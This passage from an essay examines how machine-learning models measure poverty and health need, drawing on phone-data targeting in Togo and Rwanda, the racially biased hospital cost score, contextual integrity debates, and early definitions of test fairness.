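If both known correlations are 0.8, the lower limit is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (2019) treats a correlation as the cosine of an angle, and the formula follows from this. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If the index is 37 degrees from poverty, and the model is another 37 degrees away in the same direction, the model is 74 degrees from poverty, and the cosine of 74 degrees is 0.28.

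| Model and index | Index and poverty | Lowest possible for model and poverty | If the leftover errors are unrelated | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.49 | 1.00 |

If the model correlates with the index at 0.7 and the index correlates with poverty at 0.7, the model might still have no correlation with poverty. R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* gives the rule that two positive correlations guarantee a positive third one only if their squares add up to more than 1. In Rwanda, the model and the index correlated at 0.68, so the index would have to correlate with poverty at more than 0.73 to guarantee a positive correlation between the model and poverty.

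The errors determine where the true figure falls in the range. Suppose two families own the same things and so have the same index score, but one has started skipping meals because the father is ill. If that family phones relatives for help, and the model has learned that people who make more calls tend to be richer, it will rate the hungry family as better off. If such errors are common enough, the correlation falls towards the bottom of the range.

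If the family saves money by making fewer calls, the model may rate it as poorer than the index does. In testing, this difference counts as an error, although the model is closer to the truth. Mussgnug makes the same point about regions where a survey's definition of poverty fits badly. An apparent error in predicting the index can be an improvement in measuring poverty, and developers who aim only to reproduce the index will try to remove it.

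The bottom of the range is unlikely, because the model's errors would have to follow the worst possible pattern without exception. But the ministry can't work out from the two correlations where in the range its model falls. Finding out requires comparing the model's scores with a better measure of poverty for the same households.

### The model as a calibrated instrument

Mussgnug's solution is to think of the model as a measuring instrument that its developers have calibrated. He takes the idea of calibration from Eran Tal, a philosopher who studies precision measurement. Tal distinguishes an instrument's indication, such as the level of the liquid in a thermometer, from a measurement outcome, a claim about the thing being measured, such as the temperature of a room.

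Tal's example is a caliper, a tool with sliding jaws for measuring thickness. To calibrate it, a technician puts metal blocks of known length between the jaws and records the readings. She works out how the readings depend on block length and on disturbances such as room temperature, and revises this account, and if necessary the caliper, until the two agree. Tal calls this *forward calibration* because it goes from known lengths to readings. When she later measures a bolt, she uses *backward calibration*, working from the reading to the length that best explains it.

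Social scientists often have no instrument of this kind and must rely on statistics that somebody else collected. According to Marcel Boumans, the statistical model then serves as the instrument. Mussgnug also draws on Boumans's work and applies this idea to machine learning. The survey scores replace the metal blocks, the phone records replace the readings, and the learning algorithm makes the adjustments that a technician would make by hand. He therefore calls the result an *automatically calibrated model-based measurement*. A watch set by an atomic clock measures time rather than predicting the atomic clock. On this view, the model likewise measures poverty, and its developers are responsible for how well it does so.

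The analogy is imperfect because a technician knows the length of her blocks far better than anyone knows the poverty of a household. She also knows that heat affects the caliper and can correct for it, whereas a learning algorithm usually converts phone records into scores without any account of how poverty changes phone use. If something disturbs that relationship, the developers may not notice. People can compare a model's scores with a better measure of poverty even if the scores are called predictions. Calling them measurements is useful mainly because it makes that comparison the developers' responsibility. Mussgnug assigns it to them because they know the model best, though economists are likely to know more about what to compare it with.

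### Cash transfers in Togo

In Togo the developers and the economists worked together. The government launched a cash programme called Novissi in April 2020 for people who lost work in the COVID-19 lockdowns. It had no register of poor households, and the last census, from 2011, contained no data on wealth. At first it paid informal workers around the capital, identifying them by the occupations listed on the electoral roll. It then decided to reach the poorest people in the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest administrative units, and had enough money for 29% of them.

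In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022), Aiken, Bellue and colleagues explain how they helped. They identified the poorest cantons from wealth estimates based on satellite images. In September 2020 they surveyed 8,915 mobile subscribers by phone and trained a model to predict each person's poverty score from phone use. People the model placed below $1.25 a day could then register for the money on a mobile phone.

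The poverty score was a *proxy means test*, a formula that estimates a household's consumption from facts that are easier to collect, such as its possessions. The score explained about 48% of the variation in consumption. A proxy means test predicts another measurement, and governments used such formulas long before they had machine learning, so predictive reframing began with poverty economists rather than AI developers.

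The team compared the model with other ways of choosing recipients. The table gives the percentage of the poorest 29% that each method would miss.

| Method | Rural programme, judged by the proxy means test | Simulated national programme, judged by consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 61% | 55% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
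| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Machine learning on phone records | 53% | 50% |
| Proxy means test | – | 37% |

In the rural programme, machine learning beat every other method the government could have used, but it still missed more than half of the people it was supposed to find. A proxy means test did much better in the national simulation, but the government would have needed data on every household to use it.

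The column on consumption is the kind of direct check Mussgnug's argument calls for. In the rural survey, the model's correlation with the proxy means test was only 0.38. The proxy means test captures 48% of the variation in consumption, so its correlation with consumption is about 0.69. Given only those two correlations, the correlation between the model and consumption could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.93. Using an in-person survey from 2018 and 2019, the team found a rank correlation of 0.45 between phone-based scores and consumption, but this was for the national simulation, not the scores that decided the rural payments. The team had planned a large in-person survey for early 2021 but had to postpone it because of a new wave of COVID-19.

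The researchers also checked for unfairness and found that the model was not systematically more likely to wrongly exclude women than men. But the programme required access to a phone, and in rural areas only 33% of women owned one, compared with 71% of men. People could borrow a phone if they had their own SIM card, so the gap in access was probably smaller than the gap in ownership. Still, a fair model could not help women who had no way to register. Only about 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 28% of those who tried failed.

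Mussgnug worries that people cannot understand or challenge decisions made by an opaque model, which breaks a norm of transparency in poverty measurement. In Togo, keeping that norm might have meant reaching fewer of the poorest people. The government could have paid the people who spent least on calls and texts, a rule anyone can understand. This would have reached 32 of every 100 people in the poorest group, while the opaque model reached 47. A defender of transparency has to explain why it is worth reaching 15 fewer people, or find a clearer model that works as well.

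The model also went out of date quickly. When the phone data or the model were about 18 months old, its accuracy fell by 4–6%, and the share of payments going to the right people fell by 10–14%. These losses nearly cancelled its advantage over choosing recipients by area. Mussgnug's comparison with instruments fits this case, since an instrument that drifts needs recalibrating, and recalibrating this model requires another survey.

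### Did the money help?

If phone records can show who is poor, they might also show whether a payment made people less poor, and researchers could then evaluate aid without interviewing thousands of people. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*, tested this on the same programme. They had randomly assigned 27,673 of the 49,083 people who qualified and registered to receive five monthly payments of about $13 to $15.50 straight away. The other 21,410 got the same total from June 2021 and did not know beforehand that they would. In May 2021 interviewers phoned people from both groups and completed 9,511 usable interviews.

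The interviews showed small improvements among people who received the money. Food security rose by 0.06 standard deviations and mental health by 0.07, and people rated their economic status slightly higher. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another.) The researchers then tried to detect the same effects using only phone records and machine learning. A model trained on the pre-programme survey detected no improvement in any outcome. A model trained on the later interviews detected less than half of the gain in mental health, no significant gain in food security, and a gain in access to health care that the interviews did not confirm.

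The models were not good enough at predicting the outcomes that had changed. Before the programme, phone records explained 14% of the variation in the proxy means test but only 0.2% in food security. Aiken and colleagues suggest several reasons. Everyone in the trial was poor, so there were few large differences to detect. Long-term poverty in Togo is also concentrated in particular places, and phone records show where people live, whereas hunger is spread more evenly. And a family that eats a little better this month may not use its phone any differently. A model used to identify who had received the payments did barely better than chance until the researchers gave it the mobile money records in which the payments appeared.

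According to the interviews, the payments had no effect on the proxy means test, which depends on long-term conditions that a few small payments would hardly change. Even a model that predicted the test score perfectly would therefore have led the government to conclude that the programme had achieved nothing, when people were in fact eating better. Such predictions would be accurate but would make a bad measure of the programme's effect. The same score was a reasonable basis for choosing the recipients, so its validity depends on the decision it is meant to inform.

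In the published version, *Estimating impact with surveys versus digital traces* (2025), the team also combined the predictions with survey data collected after the payments and got results similar to those from the survey alone. J-PAL's summary of the study, *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys to Evaluate the Impact*, notes that larger payments might be easier to detect. A study in Kenya gives this some support. Huang and colleagues used satellite images of housing to evaluate one-off payments of $1,000 and got estimates similar to those from a survey there, though noisier.

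### Poverty maps and the older methods

Economists could map poverty in small areas before they had satellite images. A national survey may include only a handful of households in a given town, which is too few for a reliable poverty rate. *Small-area estimation* addresses this by combining the survey with a census or other records. Machine learning is another way to make these estimates, and developers usually judge their maps by how closely they match the survey's estimates for each area.

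Corral Rodas, Henderson and Segovia Juarez (2023), in *Poverty Mapping in the Age of Machine Learning*, tested whether this is a good way to judge a map. They treated a very large Mexican survey from 2015 as a complete census, which gave them "true" poverty rates to compare estimates with. They then drew 500 samples from it, as if each were an ordinary survey, and used each sample to estimate poverty by machine learning and by the standard methods.

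They found that the usual test can favour the wrong map. The World Bank's *Can machine learning help us create a better poverty map?*, by the same economists, gives two reasons. The survey's estimates for small areas are noisy, so a map's agreement with them can differ a lot from its agreement with the truth. Correlation also ignores systematic error. If the true poverty rates in three towns are 20%, 30% and 40%, and a map shows 10%, 20% and 30%, the correlation is perfect although every rate is ten percentage points too low. A government that used this map to set its budget would set aside too little money.

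The machine learning method rivalled the standard methods when the economists gave it census data. With only the publicly available geographic data, which is closest to what most developers use, it did poorly and was no better than the standard methods at directing aid. Other economists have found satellite data more useful when they add it to a survey. In *Small Area Estimation of Monetary Poverty in Mexico Using Satellite Imagery*, Newhouse, Merfeld and colleagues report that the combination made poverty estimates for Mexican municipalities more accurate.

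Another norm of small-area estimation is to state how uncertain each estimate is, which machine learning models often don't do. *Improving Estimates of Mean Welfare and Uncertainty in Developing Countries* (Merfeld, Newhouse and Dang, 2025) presents a way to do this. Its machine learning estimates were more precise than the standard ones, and its uncertainty ranges were more likely to contain the true value, mainly because they were wider.

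Development economists have applied many of their own norms to the new tool. They compared it with existing methods, published its errors, tested it against consumption and showed that its usual test was unsound. Mussgnug's 2025 statement that machine learning practitioners "commonly fail to validate" their metrics therefore seems too broad, at least for work in which economists took part. Blumenstock worked on both the Rwandan study and the much more careful studies in Togo. But the Mexican test came eight years after the Rwandan paper, and in Togo the payments began before the team had published its evaluation. The economists also had to do more than apply old rules, because they could not learn from existing practice how fast a model of phone use would go out of date.

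### Where surveys are old or missing

The strongest argument for these models is that the alternative is often very bad. Angola held no census between 1970 and 2014, and its official population grew by more than 400% in that time. According to Aiken and colleagues, only half of the poorest countries had completed a census in the previous ten years. Blumenstock and colleagues report that a typical national household survey costs more than $1 million and takes 12 to 18 months, whereas their phone survey cost $12,000 and took four weeks. They also found that 2009 phone data matched the distribution of wealth in Rwanda's 2010 survey better than the 2007 survey did. An official choosing the poorest districts in 2010 would have done better with the phone model than with a properly conducted survey that was three years old.

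The $12,000 doesn't include the government survey that the team used to choose its questions and check its map. The models extend what surveys can cover, but someone still has to carry out the surveys. Aiken and colleagues, who studied Togo, recommend phone data as a supplement in crises and in places where other data are missing or out of date, and say their results do not justify replacing the traditional methods.

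According to the review *Poverty Mapping* (2026), phone records identified households eligible for an anti-poverty programme in Afghanistan about as well as survey-based measures did, and the two worked better together. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) made a more detailed comparison in Bangladesh, where they had to choose the 22,000 poorest of 106,000 households for payments of $300. They surveyed the consumption of 5,000 households and compared phone records, a proxy means test and the opinions of neighbours. The proxy means test was the most accurate, but it requires a visit to every household, which uses money that could go to the poor. The less accurate phone method can therefore do more good when a programme has a small budget and many households to screen. The researchers estimate that it would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries'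 social assistance programmes.

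## Health care cost as a measure of health need, and whether old norms deserve trust

In the poverty studies, economists found the new models' weaknesses by applying their own field's standards. A case from American health care is harder to reconcile with the inheritance view, because the developers made a mistake that was already customary in the field.

Many American hospitals and insurers run care management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses help from dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software that scores every patient to help decide who gets one. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the largest products without naming its maker.

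The researchers obtained the scores, bills and medical records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores for its programme, and asked doctors to consider the others in the top 45%. The researchers compared Black and white patients who had the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were in worse health than white patients with the same score. Their diabetes was more severe, by an amount that other research links to a 30% difference in death rates.

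### A score trained on bills

The developers had left race out of the data and trained the model on insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. They used that cost as the reference measurement for the construct, health need. This is predictive reframing again, since the hospital wanted to know how much help a patient needed and the developers set out to predict cost.

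A bill depends on the care people receive as well as how ill they are. Suppose two men have diabetes, high blood pressure and failing kidneys. One has a car and paid sick leave, sees his specialists regularly, and costs his insurer $10,000 a year. The other loses a day's wages for every appointment, so he skips most of them and costs $8,200. A model that predicts both bills perfectly will rank the second man lower, though he is just as ill and probably needs a nurse's help more.

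In the hospital's data, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Less of the money went on surgery and specialists, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point out that poorer people still have more trouble with transport, childcare and time off work. They also cite evidence that many Black patients distrust the health system and that doctors perceive them differently. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

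The problem was easy to miss. Black patients had higher average costs than white patients ($8,442 against $7,540) because they were much sicker. At any given score, Black and white patients later had about the same costs. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who checked whether the score predicted costs equally well for both groups would have approved it.

### Changing the target

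In the paper's simulation, the researchers replaced white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase shows how large the disparity was, but a hospital could not expect the same result from better software, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model would have to predict. The simulation also only replaced white patients with Black ones, whereas a score based on illness would move up some white patients who are very ill but have small bills.

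For a more realistic estimate, the team trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| What the model predicts | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of everyone's costs | Share of everyone's active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
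| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The models differed much less in how well they found expensive or sick patients, so a developer comparing only their accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one. Someone has to decide what the programme is for before choosing between them.

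Doctors decided about most of the patients, but their involvement barely changed the outcome. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who enrolled. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Picking those with the most predicted illnesses at each level of the score would have given 26.9%. The doctors don't deserve all the blame, because enrolment also depended on administrative rules and other things the researchers couldn't observe.

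After finishing the analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the maker, which repeated it on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the paper appeared in October 2019, they were working on a better version, the researchers without pay, and hoped to include it in a later release. The repair required people who knew enough about health care to choose a better target, but no new statistical technique.

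### Cost was the field's own measure

Cost was already a usual target in the field when the developers chose it. The case would be a perfect example for Mussgnug if they had instead chosen it because they knew nothing about health care. In *Accuracy of Claims-Based Risk Scoring Models* (2016), Hileman and Steele compared more than 40 models for the Society of Actuaries, a professional body for people who calculate insurance risks. They judged the models by how well they predicted spending, as the Society's studies had done in 1996, 2002 and 2007. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies built similar models.

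Researchers outside the United States also followed this custom. In *Comparison of alternative risk adjustment measures for predictive modeling* (2010), Chang, Lee and Weiner looked for high-risk patients in Taiwan by predicting who would have high medical expenses. In *Predictive risk modelling in the Spanish population* (2013), Orueta, Nuño-Solinis and colleagues tested standard models for a similar purpose on nearly two million people in the Basque Country. However, the review *Prediction Models for Future High-Need High-Cost Healthcare Use* found that programmes had also defined their patients by previous hospital stays or by their illnesses.

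Cost is a sensible target for some purposes. Hileman and Steele explain that, under American insurance reforms, insurers whose customers are healthier than average must compensate those whose customers are sicker, and risk scores determine the amounts. An insurer wants to know how large the bills will be, so a model that predicts bills has the right target. The same kind of score is less suited to deciding who needs a nurse. Hospitals had some reason to use it, because they ran the programmes that provided nurses partly to save money. But the programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home.

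The developers' decision to train their model on cost therefore matched the field's usual practice. Yet others in the field knew the problem with that practice. Obermeyer and colleagues say that researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients with the same needs. The comparative study *How are population-based funding formulae for healthcare composed?* warns that formulas based on past use of services can reinforce disparities when a group uses fewer services than it needs. Four of the seven formulas it compares include some adjustment for unmet need. New Zealand and the Australian state of New South Wales, for example, give extra weight to indigenous and deprived populations.

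Health researchers also had a suitable way to check the score. In *Need-based resource allocation* (2009), Kephart and Asada noted that there was no agreed best indicator of health need, so they estimated the needs of Canadian provinces with different sets of indicators and checked whether the results were consistent. Obermeyer and colleagues did much the same when they compared bills with diagnoses and laboratory results. Most of them worked in public health or hospitals, so they came largely from the field that had accepted the fault they found.

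The actuaries also had a check for bias, but it would not have worked here. Hileman and Steele calculated whether each model predicted too much or too little spending for groups such as people of a particular age and sex, or people with a particular illness. They did not do this by race. If they had, the score that Obermeyer's team studied would probably have done well, because it predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. This kind of check can only find errors in predicting cost, so it would have missed the score's fault, which was that it predicted cost instead of health need.

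The inheritance view is still defensible after this case if developers inherit a field's standards for testing measures as well as its usual choice of measure. But those standards help little unless someone can apply them, and companies generally keep such models and their data secret. The researchers needed unusual access to make an otherwise ordinary comparison.

### Target specification bias

A model trained to predict illness instead of cost is an improvement, but it may still have the wrong target. In *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023), the philosopher Eran Tal defines target specification bias as a mismatch between the quantity that decision makers want to know and the one that a model's reference measurements are meant to record. He calls using cost to stand for illness "proxy bias", a narrower fault in which the two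 quantities are of different kinds. Developers can often fix it by choosing a better target. Target specification bias can remain even when both quantities are of the same kind, usually because the decision maker wants to know what would happen in circumstances that don't exist.

Tal's main example is from 1995, when Rich Caruana, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, helped build models to advise hospitals on which pneumonia patients to admit. His neural network predicted deaths well. But a second model, which learned explicit rules from the same data, contained the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The computer scientists talked to doctors and found the likely reason. Doctors often sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment kept many of them alive.

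The records of deaths were correct, and the doctors had done their job well. But a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient wants to know how likely that patient is to die if everyone gets the same treatment, and no hospital's records contain that. If a hospital had followed the model, it might have sent asthmatic patients home because intensive care had saved earlier ones.

The care management programme has a similar problem. Tal mentions that doctors in the United States typically diagnose skin cancer later in Black patients. If they also diagnose diabetes later, a count of recorded illnesses will still understate how ill Black patients are. More importantly, the hospital wants to know who would benefit from a place, but nobody can observe the same patient's health both with the programme and without it. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals therefore assume the people with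 the greatest needs will benefit most. That may be wrong for someone whose illness is too advanced for a nurse's advice to make much difference.

*Active Redesign of a Medicaid Care Management Strategy* (DuBard and Jackson, 2018) describes an attempt to predict benefit directly in a North Carolina programme for people on Medicaid, the public insurance for those with low incomes. DuBard and Jackson used a control group of 14,839 people to estimate the expected cost of each of 23,455 patients, compared this with the actual cost, and trained a score to predict the difference. This is closer to the right question, but it measures benefit in dollars. A woman who starts seeing a doctor after years without treatment may become both healthier and more expensive, and she would count as a failure in a score based on savings.

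Tal proposes to deal with the problem as physicists deal with measuring time. The official definition of the second refers to an undisturbed caesium atom, which does not exist. Laboratories build clocks that approximate it, estimate how far each clock departs from the ideal, and include the remaining uncertainty in their results. Similarly, developers should define the ideal quantity and report how accurately the model estimates it. On this view, fairness need not reduce accuracy. Giving asthmatic patients a higher priority makes the pneumonia model worse at reproducing the death records but better at answering the doctor's question.

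Physicists have a good theory of what disturbs a caesium atom, but nobody has an equally good theory of how distrust of doctors affects medical bills. People must also decide which differences between patients to remove from the ideal case. Tal accepts that patients, doctors and insurers may disagree about this and recommends consulting them.

Tal's argument gives some support to both sides of the wider dispute. Doctors explained the asthma rule, so medical knowledge was essential. But Tal took his remedy from physics because he thought the usual way of reporting accuracy was inadequate for medical decisions. A method from another field can sometimes supply something that neither developers nor doctors had worked out.

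### Contextual integrity

The presumption in favour of a field's customs, which can be this badly wrong, comes from contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's account of when a use of personal information violates privacy. Ten strangers who each glance into your shopping trolley on a different day may together see as much as a company that records every trip, but most people would object only to the company. Nissenbaum explains this by arguing that people have expectations about who receives information and on what terms, and that these expectations differ between settings such as shops, schools and hospitals.

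In *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology* (2025), Prégent sets out the test, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Identify the setting and its purposes. In health care, for example, these include curing illness and relieving suffering.
2. Describe how information moves, including who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions people pass it on.
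3. Compare this with the established practice. If the new practice departs from it, treat the departure as a *prima facie* violation, meaning one that stands unless someone can justify it.
4. Judge whether the new practice serves the values and purposes of the setting. If it does, accept it despite the departure.

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she drinks heavily, and the doctor tells a liver specialist. Patients expect this, so it needs no justification. If an app passes the same information to an advertiser, both the recipient and the conditions of sharing have changed, and the change seems unlikely to help cure anyone. If a hospital passes it to researchers investigating a drug's dangerous side effects, the recipient is also new, but the benefit to patients may justify sharing it.

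Established norms are a reasonable starting point because people have often adjusted them over many years in response to experience. A newcomer may not see the purpose of a confidentiality rule until breaking it has done some damage.

In its original form, the test would have done little for the patients whom the score ranked too low. An evaluator might have asked whether an insurer's claims should be used to select patients for a hospital programme, but the score would have been biased even if all the information had gone to the right people on the right terms. Mussgnug's wider version is more useful here because it also covers a field's methods.

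### Harms that break no norm

The philosopher Elizabeth O'Neill had already extended the framework to technology in general in 2022. She defines a setting's integrity as the extent to which its norms and practices advance the shared ends of the people in it. An evaluator considers which norms a new technology would disturb, within one setting and across several, and how it would affect people's individual and shared ends. The evaluator then decides whether the change is acceptable, and at this stage may reject the society's ends and appeal to other moral principles.

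In *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change* (2022), van de Poel called this a useful addition to the methods for assessing technology but doubted that it could find every important harm. Coal plants damaged the climate without necessarily breaking any social norm, because many norms date from a time when few people worried about the environment. Digital technology can reinforce existing injustices while following all the established rules. Social media mix friendship, work and public debate, so people don't know which norms apply, and they may need new ones.

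The hospital score fits van de Poel's point about injustice almost exactly. Earlier risk scores also predicted cost, so compared with them it broke no norm and gave an evaluator nothing to flag. It clearly departs from the practice of a doctor who chooses patients according to their needs, and someone could argue that this is the proper comparison. But an evaluator would probably make that comparison only if she already suspected that cost was a bad measure of need.

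Van de Poel also objects that the approach is too conservative. O'Neill had appealed to "Chesterton's fence", the advice not to remove a fence until you know why somebody put it up. Van de Poel has some sympathy with this, but he points out that a norm may have lasted because it suits powerful people. And when a problem is new, as climate change was, keeping old norms too long can be more dangerous than abandoning them too soon.

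In her reply, *Balancing Caution and the Need for Change* (2023), O'Neill concedes that some harmful technologies do not threaten contextual integrity. She answers that her procedure can still identify them, because the evaluator also considers how the technology affects people's ends and can bring in independent moral arguments. For example, someone in a society that cared only about industry and wealth could still condemn a coal plant by arguing that nature has value in itself.

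This reply protects the procedure but makes it less useful. If the last step can include any moral argument, the procedure cannot really go wrong, but the moral argument alone settles the coal case and the earlier study of norms adds nothing. For the hospital score, patients' goals would have been a better place to start, since nearly all patients want to be healthy. Even so, the evaluator would have had to compare how ill patients of different races were at the same score to discover that the programme was failing some of them.

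O'Neill is more persuasive about conservatism. She argues that the presumption should be stronger for a norm that is old and poorly understood, and weaker for one that is recent, is well understood, or dates from very different conditions. Even for a very old practice, the presumption can be outweighed. She imagines an evaluator who approves of artificial wombs, despite the many norms they would upset, because they would greatly improve the health of mothers and babies.

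By these rules, the custom of predicting cost deserved little protection. Actuaries had been comparing such scores since at least 1996, which is not long for a social norm. It was well understood that the scores were used for paying insurers, and someone who knew this could see that choosing patients for a nurse's help was a different purpose. The rules would have made the custom easier to abandon, but they would not have prompted anyone to question it.

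### Disagreement about where to start

Prégent makes a more basic criticism, that people can get the answer they want by choosing what to compare a technology with. Her example is Nissenbaum's own treatment of web searches. Nissenbaum compared search engines to libraries, which keep borrowing records confidential, and concluded that search companies should be similarly discreet. But newspapers and the Yellow Pages are also public sources of information, and they are governed by open access. An evaluator who compared search engines to these instead might find nothing wrong with a company that tracks searches.

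Even a single setting can have rival norms. American librarians had a professional commitment to confidentiality, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the USA Patriot Act allowed the government to obtain library records. Prégent argues that the framework gives no reliable way to decide which norm should prevail, and that the purposes of a setting are just as open to dispute. Nissenbaum says American health care exists to cure illness and relieve suffering, but someone who looked at how the system is organized could reply that it mostly pursues commercial values such as efficiency.

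The hospital score gives low priority to sick people with small bills. That makes it a bad score if the purpose of care management is to relieve suffering, but it does fairly well if the purpose is to control spending. Evaluators who agreed on every fact could therefore still disagree about whether the score suited care management.

However, Prégent seems too pessimistic when she accepts the sociologist James Rule's view that agreement on such questions is almost impossible. The company that made the score had a commercial interest in defending it. Yet after seeing the evidence, it repeated the analysis and helped test a different target. The new target still included cost, so the two purposes still conflicted, but the company accepted that illness mattered.

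Prégent argues that, in privacy assessments, evaluators cannot judge some disruptive technologies by a setting's old norms and values, because the technologies change these so deeply, and new ones have not yet formed. Her examples include civil aviation, the World Wide Web and the contraceptive pill. Evaluators could apply contextual integrity to such technologies only in retrospect. She also argues against borrowing norms from a different setting, because the framework is justified by the idea that each setting has developed norms to suit itself.

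That ban would stop people from picking a convenient comparison, but it would also rule out some helpful ones. The comparison with libraries is a good argument that a record of what someone reads, on paper or on a screen, can reveal a lot about them. Another difficulty, which Prégent admits, is that she has no clear threshold for when a technology counts as disruptive. The hospital score would presumably fall below any such threshold, since it automated a kind of decision that hospitals already made, without changing their values. Her argument about disruption therefore has little force against it, unlike her argument about competing norms and purposes.

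### What a conditional presumption can settle

Mussgnug accepts that the worry about conservatism is justified, but he defends a "measured and conditional" conservatism, which means giving established norms initial respect without always following them. He acknowledges that many of these norms rest on racism, sexism, class prejudice or colonial history, and he thinks introducing AI can be a good occasion to reconsider them. In his view, developers who want to do so should explain what is wrong with the existing norm and coordinate the change with the field's other norms.

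This is a good answer to anyone who thinks he wants to preserve every custom. A developer who wanted to replace cost with illness as the target could have pointed to the unequal spending on Black patients and argued that the old target defeated the programme's purpose. The presumption would reasonably have required her to make that argument, and she could have won it.

The reply does not address developers who follow a norm, because the presumption requires only those who depart from one to justify themselves. The company that trained its score on cost was following the custom, so it would not have had to justify its choice, whereas a rival that used illness would have. This is a practical example of van de Poel's objection, and adding conditions on when people may break a norm does not answer it.

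Mussgnug could respond that the company did break a norm. He counts methodological requirements among the norms of a field, and health researchers had good reason to test a measure of need against other indicators. If those requirements bound the company, it should have tested cost this way before hospitals used it to choose patients. This is probably his best defence, but it depends on ranking a field's norms when they conflict, and he gives no rule for that.

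One plausible rule is to trust a field's methods for finding errors more than its usual measures. Comparing cost with blood test results can show that cost is a poor guide to illness, however long the field has used it. But the actuaries' check for bias was also such a method, and it assumed that cost was the right measure. So before relying on an inherited check, a hospital has to ask whether the check tests what the programme is meant to achieve.

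Some researchers have moved in this direction while still using cost. In *Identifying persistent high-cost patients in the hospital for care management* (2024), de Ruijter, Kaplan and colleagues developed models for Dutch hospitals to predict which patients will remain expensive. They note that the recommended way to choose patients for care management combines such predictions with a clinical assessment of each patient's needs.

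## Definitions of fairness in testing and in machine learning

The hospital score predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, which made it a fair predictor of cost by a definition that T. Anne Cleary proposed in 1966. Cleary worked for the Educational Testing Service and studied the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT), which American colleges use to choose students. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 had recently outlawed discrimination by employers and by universities that took federal money, and people wanted to know whether tests broke the law. Test researchers spent about ten years trying to define fair selection. Machine learning researchers took up the same problem around 2011 and arrived at several of the same definitions.

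### Fair selection in the 1960s and 1970s

In *Test Bias*, Cleary (1966) defines a test as biased if predictions based on it are consistently too high or too low for some group. Suppose a college uses SAT scores to predict students' grades, and students from one ethnic minority regularly earn better grades than predicted. The college will probably turn away some good students from that group. Cleary compared scores with grades for Black and white students at three racially integrated colleges. At two of them, she found no significant difference between the two groups in how scores related to grades. At the third, the predictions for Black students were too high, so the test was slightly biased in their favour. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) report in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, a history of these definitions, that larger studies later found the same overprediction.

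Robert Guion, who studied hiring, wrote in 1966 that discrimination is unfair when people with equal chances of succeeding in a job have unequal chances of getting it. He also wrote that "the fulfillment of ethical responsibility begins with technical competence", which is close to Mussgnug's view of validation. But an employer can only estimate an applicant's chance of success. In 1971 Einhorn and Bass turned Guion's idea into a rule, under which an employer sets pass marks so that people who only just pass are equally likely to fail at the job, whatever their group.

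These approaches can exclude a group with lower average scores when the test is a weak predictor. Many capable people then score badly, and more of them fall below the pass mark in the lower-scoring group. In response, Robert Thorndike proposed in 1971 that employers and colleges select from each group in proportion to the number who could succeed. If 50% of one group and 80% of another could do the job, the percentages selected should be in the ratio 50 to 80.

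In *Bias in Selection*, a 1972 report for the American College Testing Program, Cole was more concerned with the applicants who would succeed if selected. Under her "equal opportunity model", those applicants have the same chance of selection in every group. She wanted the institution to bear the consequences of a bad test. Under Cleary's definition, a group whose performance the test predicts poorly can lose nearly all its places, but under Cole's, the college must admit more of that group until it finds a better test.

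Cole compared the definitions using invented cases. In one, 400 majority and 100 minority applicants compete for 100 places. A given test score predicts the same performance in both groups, but the minority applicants have lower average scores. About 31% of the minority applicants could succeed, compared with 50% of the majority applicants.

| Definition of fairness | Minority applicants selected | Majority applicants selected |
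|---|---|---|
| Cleary | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Einhorn and Bass | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Thorndike | 13.3% | 21.6% |
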